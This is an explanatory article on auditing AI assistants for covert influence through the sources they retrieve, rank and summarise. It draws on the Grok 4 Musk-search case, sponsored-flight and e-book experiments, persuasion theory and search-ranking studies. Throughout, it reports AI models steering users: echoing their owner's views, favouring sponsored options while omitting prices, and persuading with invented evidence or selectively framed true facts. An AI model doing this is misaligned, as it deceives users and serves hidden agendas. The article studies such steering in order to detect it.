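# Detecting covert influence through what an AI assistant retrieves

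## Retrieval, influence and the basic ideas of an audit

An AI assistant with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, writes the search queries, reads some of the results and bases its answer on a few of them. The user sees only the answer and perhaps a handful of links. The assistant's choice of queries and sources can change the user's decision even when every sentence in the answer is true. An audit for covert influence uses the assistant's outputs or records to test whether its choice of documents favours one option over another, and on whose behalf.

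An unusually visible case came in July 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4. In *Grok*, the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) asked the model to name in one word the side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok's reasoning log showed a search of X, Musk's social network, for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". That search and a web search for Musk's stance returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel". The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. Its instruction for controversial questions was to find sources representing all parties. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked an uncontroversial question, such as which type of mango is best, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

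xAI confirmed the behaviour on 15 July. By its account the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that xAI had built it, and so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

The query introduced the imbalance in this case before any documents came back, and a reader who saw only the one-word answer could not have guessed it. The case came to light because Grok displayed its searches. However, it is weak evidence of how often this happens. In another user's run of the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a comparison table.

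### The search loop

Retrieval is the whole process in which an assistant writes queries, receives results, opens some of them and decides what to pass on. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of it in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations, with search traces, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company.

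The assistant first decides whether to search. Given the same prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. The operator's instructions account for part of such gaps. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3-chat's instructions to o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models themselves.

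The assistant then chooses the wording of the query. Nearly 80% of users' prompts ran to more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the assistant usually leaves something out. For a question about a medical device, a query that keeps the word "benefits" will bring back different studies from one that keeps "complications". The assistant also draws on what the user said earlier. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in first queries to the conversation history, so two people who type the same question may set off different searches.

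A search engine then returns a few results, on average about 5 per query for DeepSeek and 14 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT made several queries per question, so it collected around 43 links for each question. Ten websites supplied 21% of the results ChatGPT received and 32% of those Grok received. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on both platforms but were absent from Claude's. The search engine has already selected these results from a larger candidate pool, meaning all the documents that the assistant could have shown for a question. An auditor who looks only at the results the model receives will therefore miss whatever the search engine left out.

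The assistant opens and reads some of the pages on the list. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025 and found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited roughly 10 relevant pages per question and cited three to four. OpenAI's models seemed to cite nearly everything they read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs before outsiders saw them, since 7% of the pages its models cited did not appear in the logs. Those models are long out of date, but any search log can leave out pages the assistant read.

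An assistant that searches in rounds can stop after any of them. If it tends to stop once the evidence looks good for one option, it favours that option even if it rejects no documents. In the donated conversations, Claude sent one query at a time and used the results to write the next, while the other three assistants sent several at once. On all four platforms, the queries grew more specific from round to round.

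Last, the assistant orders and presents what it has kept. Grok cited 1.8% of the links it received and DeepSeek 34%. The links under an answer are also a poor guide to what shaped it, because between 14% and 53% of the claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok came from pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited.

A summary can favour one side through its order and wording even when it includes all the facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse. Each model summarised them twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The models almost never dropped a fact, but when they wrote for the institution, the share of favourable–adverse pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points across the models, and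 the wording shifted in the institution's favour. The low rate of omission does not carry over to a searching assistant, which has to leave out most of its material because 43 web pages do not fit into a summary as easily as six short facts.

An assistant's selection policy is the rule it uses to pick documents from the candidate pool. Engineers may write this rule, or the model may learn it in training, but usually it is a mix of both.

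### Skew, influence, steering and false statements

People use several words for what went wrong with Grok, and they do not mean the same thing.

Skew is a measured imbalance in what an assistant shows. A list with four studies for a treatment and one against may reflect the balance of the research, so skew is measured against a reference policy, such as a random draw from the candidate pool or the same model without a sponsor. The measure, called tilt, is the probability that a shown document favours a given option, minus the same probability under the reference policy.

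An assistant influences a user when it changes their decision, and skew in what it retrieves does not guarantee that. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% on an ordinary search page that also pushed sponsored books upward and 20% expected by chance. The figure rose to 61.2% when the chatbot kept the same layout but was instructed to persuade. Placement therefore had little effect, and most of the increase came from the chatbot's attempts to persuade. But choosing a novel is a matter of taste, and someone weighing evidence about an unfamiliar product may depend much more on which documents the assistant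 retrieves.

Steering is a tilt that follows an objective other than the user's and moves decisions toward it. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour include a similar idea. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists avoiding "steering users with an agenda" among the things a truthful assistant must balance. Steering is covert when nobody discloses it and no single answer reveals it. An assistant that announces "this shop pays us, so its products come first" is steering openly.

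The audits described here do not look for deception by false statement, a separate problem that has had most of the attention so far. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted misleading output into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission and three touched on distortion. Fact-checking cannot fill that gap, because an assistant can steer users with documents that are all real and accurately summarised.

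### Steering without intention

A model can tilt what it retrieves without having a goal. Shi and colleagues separate behavioural deception, a side effect of training, from strategic deception, in which a system selects misleading output because it serves a goal. They add that the two can produce identical output and differ only in what best explains it. An auditor can measure tilt without settling what goes on inside the model, but the measurement alone will not identify the cause.

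Training is one possible cause. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of equivalent items labelled with different source names and asked which was better. Several models had strong and predictable favourites, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers, and a doctor might well do the same. But such preferences affect a model's choices whether or not the user shares them.

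A sponsor or operator can influence what an assistant recommends with a sentence of instruction. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, that it prioritize certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, rates ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models rarely misrepresented the facts of a flight, though some praised the sponsored one excessively or left out its price.

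Some decisions that nobody would think of as influence also change what an assistant retrieves. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, uses its title phrase for "the gradual shaping of an information environment by routine product decisions". Its main example is Reddit. The analytics company Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations held steady at 3.83% until 7 August 2026. The share began to fall the next day, when ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several queries, and was about 0.5% by mid-month. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Klonick and DiResta see no malign actor, and the case is skew by the definitions above. Outsiders can't call it steering because they don't know what the change was for or whether anyone decided differently because of it.

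### A hospital buyer and 20 studies

Suppose a hospital buyer asks an assistant whether to buy device A. The candidate pool holds 20 equally good studies, 10 in favour of the device and 10 against, and the buyer reads the five the assistant shows. Real pools are never this simple, but here the obvious reference policy is to draw five studies at random, which gives 2.5 favourable studies on average.

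Now suppose that all five studies favour the device. An assistant drawing at random would produce this 1.6% of the time, so about 16 buyers in 1,000 would get a completely one-sided list by luck. Four or more favourable studies would turn up 15% of the time, so an auditor who reports steering at four out of five would wrongly accuse an honest assistant in about one answer in seven. These percentages are false positive rates, the chance that a test indicates steering when there is none.

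The stricter rule, five out of five, raises fewer false alarms but often misses real steering. An assistant that fills each of the five places with a favourable study 70% of the time, a tilt of 20 percentage points, shows five favourable studies in only 17% of its answers. That 17% is the strict rule's statistical power, the chance that the test reports steering of a stated size when it is present. The looser rule has a power of 53% but raises more false alarms. No rule for a single answer combines high power with few false alarms at this tilt, so a buyer who asks only once can miss it.

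More answers make the audit much more reliable. With 20 answers, the auditor has 100 shown studies to count, and a random draw would make about 50 of them favourable. If the auditor raises the alarm at 58 or more, the false positive rate is just under 5%, and the power against the 70% assistant is above 99%. These figures assume that each answer is a fresh draw. If the assistant returns the same five studies every time, 20 answers give the auditor no more information than one.

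The same test is weak against a smaller tilt. If the assistant picks favourable studies 55% of the time, which adds one favourable study in every four answers, a test of 20 answers will detect the tilt only about three times in ten. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a given sample can detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For this test it is a tilt of about 12 percentage points. An auditor who gets 54 favourable studies out of 100 has good grounds to rule out the assistant that picks them 70% of the time, but almost none to rule out the one that picks them 55% of the time.

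## Misleading with true documents: the effect of selection

A small tilt can change many decisions, because each document shifts the buyer's belief and the shifts multiply. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of each shift. Suppose two studies in three favour device A if it is the better choice, and one in three if it is not. A favourable study doubles the odds that the device is better, and an unfavourable one halves them. The hospital buyer starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Four favourable studies and one unfavourable study double the odds four times and halve them once, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%.

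| Favourable studies among the five | Odds that A is better | Buyer's belief | How often, random draw | How often, assistant that picks favourable studies 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 13.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 34.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 11% | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| 0 | 1 to 32 | 3% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

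A buyer who read all 20 studies in the pool would end with a belief of 50%, because the ten doublings and ten halvings of the odds cancel out. A buyer who reads only five can't end at exactly 50%, but if the five are drawn at random, the error is equally likely to favour the device or count against it. An assistant that picks favourable studies 60% of the time, a tilt of 10 percentage points, shows three favourable studies out of five on average. Those three and the two unfavourable ones give odds of 2 to 1, or a belief of 67%. If people buy the device whenever their belief exceeds 50%, this assistant leads 68% of them to buy it, compared with 50% under a random draw.

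A tilt of 2 points gives 2.6 favourable studies on average, odds of about 1.15 to 1 and a belief of 53%. No buyer could notice a tilt this small, but it raises the share who buy from 50% to almost 54%, or about 3,700 extra purchases among 100,000 buyers.

Reading more documents doesn't help if the tilt stays the same. When the number of favourable documents equals its average, n documents with a tilt of t multiply the odds by 2 to the power 2nt. If someone read twenty documents from a large, evenly split pool, and 60% of those twenty were favourable, the odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

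### Readers who expect selection

These figures apply when the buyer takes the documents for a random sample. Suppose instead the buyer knows that the assistant found 20 studies and showed the five most favourable. A better device would almost certainly produce at least five favourable studies out of 20, but a worse one would also do so 85% of the time. Seeing the five studies should therefore raise the buyer's belief that the device is better from 50% to only 54%, compared with 97% if they had been drawn at random.

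In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom extended this reasoning, arguing that sceptical readers can force full disclosure through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose manufacturers have devices with test scores from 1 to 5, which they can prove but not fake. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume an average score of 3, so the makers of devices with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Buyers would then assume an average of 2 for the rest, so the makers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish as well. Only the makers of the worst devices would stay silent, and buyers would correctly take silence as a sign of a bad score.

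The argument holds only if the reader knows what information the sender has. If some devices have never been tested, a maker may report no score because it has none, and makers with poor scores can pass as untested by reporting nothing. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer doesn't know what other charts the salesman could have made. Someone who asks an assistant about a medical device is in much the same position, since they rarely know how many studies exist.

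Unravelling also fails when readers have limited attention. Unlike a manufacturer with one score to publish, an assistant can't show a user 43 web pages, so the user can't infer anything about the content of the pages it leaves out. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers cope with this. It put 414 students in pairs and gave each pair an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The urn held balls lettered A to D, and 45% of the balls were A's in a red urn but only 10% in a yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show one or three of those balls to the other student, the reader. The reader then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Readers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

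When the sender had a single ball and it was an A, readers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a random ball. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, almost every yellow urn would also supply at least one A. If the sender always shows the best ball, an A is then no evidence of a red urn and the right guess is 50%, but readers guessed 64%. A minority of the real senders avoided showing good letters from a yellow urn even though it cost them money, so an A did carry some information. Even after adjusting for this and comparing messages of equal quality, the analysis found that readers facing a sender with 50 balls made only about two-thirds of the correction they should have.

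These readers knew how many balls the sender had, played 30 rounds, and saw all the sender's balls after each round. Users of an assistant lack this help, so the two-thirds correction probably overstates how much they discount an assistant's choice of sources.

People also seem not to notice when a sender leaves out a topic. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes of a product expected readers to grow suspicious if they disclosed only one, but readers did not become more sceptical. A buyer who gets five studies of a device's benefits may likewise not think to ask about complications.

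A rule that an assistant must always show five studies would not help. When Farina and colleagues gave senders 10 or 50 balls to choose from, the senders filled 95% to 100% of the available places anyway, because they had enough good balls and did not need to hide bad ones.

Selection can help a reader who expects it. When the sender shows three balls, the theory predicts that readers learn more if the sender picked them from 10 than if the sender had only three, because a sender whose best three balls out of 10 are poor probably has a yellow urn. With 50 balls to pick from, the sender nearly always has good letters to show, and readers lose most of the information. The senders' actual choices followed the same pattern.

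The economists Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out general conditions under which selection helps or harms the reader, summarised in the University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*. The conditions depend on the reverse hazard rate, which is the density of the data at a given value divided by the probability of that value or anything lower. Selection always helps if the ratio of this rate in a better state of the world to the rate in a worse one rises with the value, and always harms if the ratio falls. Normally distributed errors meet the first condition. If a laboratory takes ten measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and reports the highest, the result overshoots the truth by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. A reader who knows about the ten measurements can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than from one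 random measurement, while a reader who doesn't know will overestimate by 1.54 on average.

Selection can, however, harm even a reader who knows the evidence may be selected. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) modelled a researcher who wants a treatment approved and an evaluator for whom approval has a downside. The evaluator benefited when the researcher used private knowledge of the patients to decide who got the treatment, because this reduced the noise in the comparison. But the evaluator was worse off when the researcher ran several experiments and reported selectively, which is much closer to what an assistant does when it chooses among finished studies.

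### Choosing what to investigate

An assistant can steer a user even if it hides no results and the user knows exactly how it works. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome.

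Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a deliberately imprecise investigation. Suppose it always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates a share q of the innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least one half when q is at most 3/7. If q is 3/7, then out of every 100 defendants the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

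Her reasoning is correct. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, as she believes, and everyone she acquits is innocent. But she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number she would get right by acquitting everybody without looking at any evidence, so the investigation has benefited only the prosecutor.

A search query can serve the same purpose as the prosecutor's test. Even if an assistant must pass on everything it finds, it can choose a query that always turns up praise for a good device and often turns up praise for a poor one. It can also build such a test by choosing when to stop searching. Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument works when the reader would not have taken the sender's preferred action anyway, and when a slight change in belief would not alter what the reader does. Many purchases meet these conditions. A buyer who is 30% convinced declines, as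 does one who is 10% convinced, so bad news that moves a buyer from 30% to 10% doesn't lose the seller a sale.

The example also shows that disclosure has limits. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. If an assistant published its selection policy, its influence would no longer be covert, but its users could still end up no better off than if they had never asked.

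### Selective sharing of real studies

The American tobacco industry relied on selection in the 1950s. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* to find out when it works.

In their model, scientists compare an old treatment that succeeds half the time with a new one that is slightly better, and share their results with one another. Policy makers do no research of their own. They start out doubtful about the new treatment, listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and, without fabricating any, passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

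Small experiments produce many misleading results that the propagandist can select. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and each scientist tries it on ten patients, about 26% of experiments will show fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists will then produce about five misleading results per round. In many of the simulations, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

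The propagandist has much less power when the evidence is clear. If the treatment succeeds 70% of the time, only about 5% of those ten-patient experiments mislead. If it succeeds 55% of the time but each experiment has 1,000 patients, fewer than one in 1,000 do. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more scientists. But adding scientists they didn't listen to often made them do worse, because it gave the propagandist more flukes to choose from. A bigger web may have the same effect on a user who sees only five pages of it.

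Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists multiply a policy maker's belief in the truth by a factor that averages above 1, and the propagandist multiplies it by a factor that averages below 1. If the product of the two averages is below 1, a longer debate makes the policy maker more wrong.

The model probably overstates the danger because its policy makers never suspect selection and count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist. The model probably also understates the danger, because its policy makers always hear from some scientists directly, while a user who relies only on an assistant has no such check.

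Selection can mislead even when it isn't malicious. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but their beliefs were never more accurate than when the journalist reported two results at random, and in many settings they moved much more slowly. An assistant that always shows one study for and one against will misrepresent the evidence in the same way when the research is not evenly split.

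### When the assistant may use only accurate information

People may be harder to mislead with true facts than these models suggest. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

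OpenAI's GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards but with permission to invent evidence, raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without safeguards was about as persuasive. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The increase in belief when it argued for a theory fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease when it argued against one hardly changed, at 11.0.

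Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory but made no attempt to. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations with that instruction, and the model often argued against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been when it was free to invent things. The comparison is less secure than a single randomised experiment, because the researchers recruited each sample separately and did not preregister the third study.

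The instruction reduced the share of false claims in the model's case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. The false claims that were left do not seem to explain the remaining effect, since belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true claims side by side to imply something false. This is hard to detect even with methods that score omissions, such as the one in *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), because they require a list of the facts the model could have used.

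Participants did not notice much either. In the first two experiments, where the chatbot could lie, they rated it about equally unbiased whether it promoted or debunked the theory.

In the fourth experiment, newer models again had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of request.

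That resistance may not carry over to a choice between two reasonable products. Costello and colleagues' fact-checking system rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false, so an honest search would find mostly evidence against them. An instruction to be accurate therefore rules out most of the promoter's material and gives the model a reason to refuse, because the conclusion is false. In the device A example, the same instruction rules out none of the 20 studies, and ten sound studies support the defensible conclusion that device A is a good choice.

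The size of the effect also cannot be applied directly to an assistant that only selects documents, because such an assistant does not argue with the user. Costello and colleagues' chatbot wrote about 1,250 words of argument per conversation, tailored to what the participant had said.

In the hospital example, how far the assistant can sway the buyer depends on the balance of the pool and the length of the list. If the pool is evenly split, an assistant that must show five studies can pick five favourable ones and bring the buyer to 97%. If only two of the 20 studies favour the device, the best it can do is show those two and three unfavourable ones, which leaves the buyer at 33% and unlikely to buy. But if it may show just the two favourable studies, the buyer ends up at 80%.

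## The effect of ranking on readers, and what they notice

Even an assistant that leaves nothing off its list can influence what the buyer reads through the order of the items, because few people read a list to the end. Readers tend to look at and trust the items shown first, whatever their content, which is called position bias. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people ten search results and made them spend at least two minutes on the page. About 55% clicked the first result and about 15% clicked the sixth. Earlier studies had found a much steeper fall, to about 3% at the tenth result.

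The usual model splits a click into two steps. The reader must first examine the item, which depends on its position, and must then find it attractive, which depends on its content:

P(click) = P(examined in that position) × P(attractive once examined)

Suppose hospital buyers get a list of five studies, and all of them examine the first study, 60% the second, 40% the third, 30% the fourth and 20% the fifth. A study's exposure is the share of readers' attention it receives because of its position. Dividing each percentage by their total, 250%, gives exposures of 40%, 24%, 16%, 12% and 8%. If half the buyers who examine a study open it, moving a study from fifth place to first raises its click rate from 10% to 50%.

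Suppose that only the second and fifth studies favour device A. Together they get 32% of the exposure. If the assistant swaps the first study with the fifth, the favourable studies get 64%. The list still holds two favourable studies and three unfavourable ones, so an auditor who only counts documents will find no change. Some audits therefore weight each document by its exposure.

Click rates alone do not separate a study's appeal from the effect of its position. A 10% click rate could come from an appealing study in fifth place or a dull one in first place. An operator can separate the two effects by showing different users the same study in each place. Because the content is the same, a fivefold difference in clicks must come from position. Clicks do not measure trust, however, and a reader who opens two studies may still give more weight to the one at the top.

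### The Search Engine Manipulation Effect

The best-known evidence that ranking changes opinions comes from the psychologist Robert Epstein. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Epstein (2023) described the usual procedure in testimony to the US Senate. Participants read a short paragraph about each of two election candidates and say whom they would vote for. They then spend up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, an imitation of Google with 30 real search results on five pages, and choose again.

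One group gets the results ranked from most to least favourable to candidate A, and another gets them in the opposite order. In the control group, results for the two candidates alternate. Everyone can open all 30 web pages, so the groups differ only in the order. The researchers want undecided voters, so they often show Americans an Australian election.

Epstein and Robertson found that a biased ranking shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the procedure on topics other than elections. They asked 1,137 Americans whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, or whether people are born gay or choose to be. The study excluded people with strong beliefs about the topic.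 The number of people on the side favoured by the ranking rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. The data date from March 2016. This replication covers more topics but is not an independent check, because it comes from the same institute and uses the same mock search engine.

The fracking experiment also shows why the control group matters. On a scale from –5 to 5, people who saw pro-fracking results first moved 0.7 points towards fracking, and people who saw anti-fracking results first moved 1.8 points against it. The control group, which read a mixed list, also moved 0.7 points against fracking. Compared with that group, the pro-fracking order shifted opinion by 1.4 points and the anti-fracking order by 1.0, so the pro-fracking order had the larger effect although its raw change was smaller.

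### Why the percentages look so large

Epstein and Li call their measure "manipulation power", which is the increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side, divided by the number who chose it at the start. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking chose the favoured side before searching, and 155 did afterwards. The manipulation power was therefore 25%, but the 31 extra people were only 12.6% of those who saw a biased ranking.

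When half the participants support each side at the start, the measure is twice the change in percentage points. It inflates the change even more when the favoured side starts with few supporters. If support rises from 10 people in 100 to 15, the measure is 50% for a change of five points. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 300% for a subgroup of eight people, so either one supporter became four or two became eight, and it marks the figure as questionable. The 80% that Epstein reports for some demographic groups is also hard to interpret without the number of supporters at the start.

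Epstein, Lee and colleagues calculate that a manipulation power of 39%, one of their own results, means that 19.5 of every 100 undecided voters switch, turning an even split into roughly 69 to 30. For a hypothetical election with 150 million voters, 10% of them undecided, they estimate that more than 2.9 million votes would shift. This assumes that every undecided voter gets answers favouring the same candidate, that nothing else changes their minds back, and that the shift lasts until they vote. Epstein and Li did not measure how long the shifts they found lasted, and only field trials could show whether anything similar happens outside the laboratory.

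### Testing the order alone

Other research groups have found that biased search results change people's beliefs about vaccination and medical treatments. But Draws and colleagues pointed out that in these studies, as in Epstein's, most of the results on the first page favored one viewpoint. Readers may have given extra weight to the top results, or they may have read more documents from one side.

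To separate the two explanations, Draws and colleagues analysed data from 364 people with mild opinions on questions such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Every participant got ten results, five for each side. Some saw the two sides mixed together, while others saw all five results for one side first. In the preregistered test, attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of order by about 8.6 to 1.

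This result is weaker than it looks because the test measured how far people's views moved but not in which direction. Someone who moved one point towards zoos after seeing a pro-zoo list counted the same as someone who moved one point either way after seeing a mixed list. When Draws and colleagues accounted for direction, they found a difference for the fully sorted lists. People who saw the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support on a seven-point scale, and people who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points away from it. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 100 comparisons, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication.

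The order of results may have influenced attitudes by changing which documents people opened. When supporting results came first, 74% of the documents people opened were supportive, compared with 32% when opposing results came first. People's attitudes tended to follow the balance of what they had opened. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from both sides, the order made no detectable difference to attitudes, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

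The two research groups' results differ less than their conclusions do. In Epstein and Li's experiments, the opinions of people who saw opposite rankings ended up 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). In an unplanned comparison by Draws and colleagues, the gap was about 0.5. Ranking seems to change opinions, probably in large part by influencing which documents people read.

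### When one answer replaces the list

An assistant's answer comes before any list of links, and many users read nothing else. Epstein, Lee and colleagues tested how an answer box above search results affects votes, using 1,736 Americans and two Australian elections. In one experiment the search results were evenly mixed, but the box described one candidate as better and criticised the other. The number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 38.6%. When the search results already favoured the same candidate, adding a box made no significant difference to votes, but people opened an average of 3.4 results instead of 4.3.

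In another experiment, participants asked questions of an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. These figures provide little evidence about steering with true documents, because at least one version of the answers had to be false. The researchers wrote one set and swapped the candidates' names to produce the other, so the candidate who wanted closer ties with the United States in one version wanted more trade with Russia and China in the other.

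The same problem affects a follow-up on repeated influence. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025), in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, showed 365 people content favouring one candidate on imitations of Google, Alexa and X, in random order. Support was 42.4% above its starting level after one platform, 56.5% after two and 66.7% after three, so each further platform added less. But the imitation of X included a story about a politician's holiday at taxpayers' expense, which the researchers attached to whichever candidate they wanted to harm.

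*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to what an assistant can do with accurate material. In the experiment, 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it from the headlines and snippets on that page, with instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. Readers could therefore find everything in the summary elsewhere on the page.

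Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits rated the product or practice 0.25 standard deviations more favourably, and those who read about harms rated it 0.27 less favourably. A summary of harms also made people less willing to consume the product, but a summary of benefits had no clear effect on their willingness.

The position of the summary mattered less than its presence. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top added between 0.10 and 0.17 standard deviations to the effect on attitudes and made no significant difference to intentions. Summaries of benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the topic, and people often ask an assistant because they know little. Participants couldn't click on the results, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have checked the summary against its sources.

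### Placement and persuasion in a bookshop

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues could easily have missed a placement effect of two or three percentage points, so its apparent conflict with these findings may not be real. On the search page, 22.4% of participants picked a sponsored book, which is not significantly more than the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot merely listed those books first, 26.8% picked one, which is significantly more than chance. However, the difference between the search page and the chatbot could itself be due to chance. The experiment had about 400 people per group and was designed to detect differences of around 10 points.

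The chatbot offered five books at a time and listed the one sponsored book first. In the device A example, the first of five studies got 40% of the exposure. If people had chosen books in the same proportions, about 40% would have taken the sponsored one. Five short descriptions are quick to read, so most people probably compared them all.

Persuasion raised the figure to 61.2%. The chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it often added caveats when describing the others. Cautious or flat descriptions of the other books were a better predictor of a sponsored choice than praise for the sponsored book. The models rarely made outright false claims, but they often made claims about a book's reception that nobody could check against the catalogue.

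### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the two experiments measured the effect differently, so the table reports both in the same way. The starting share is the support for the favoured side before the search in Epstein and Li, and the 20% expected by chance in Salvi and colleagues. The last column uses odds (the number of people who chose the favoured option divided by the number who did not) because they allow a fairer comparison between a choice of two and a choice of five.

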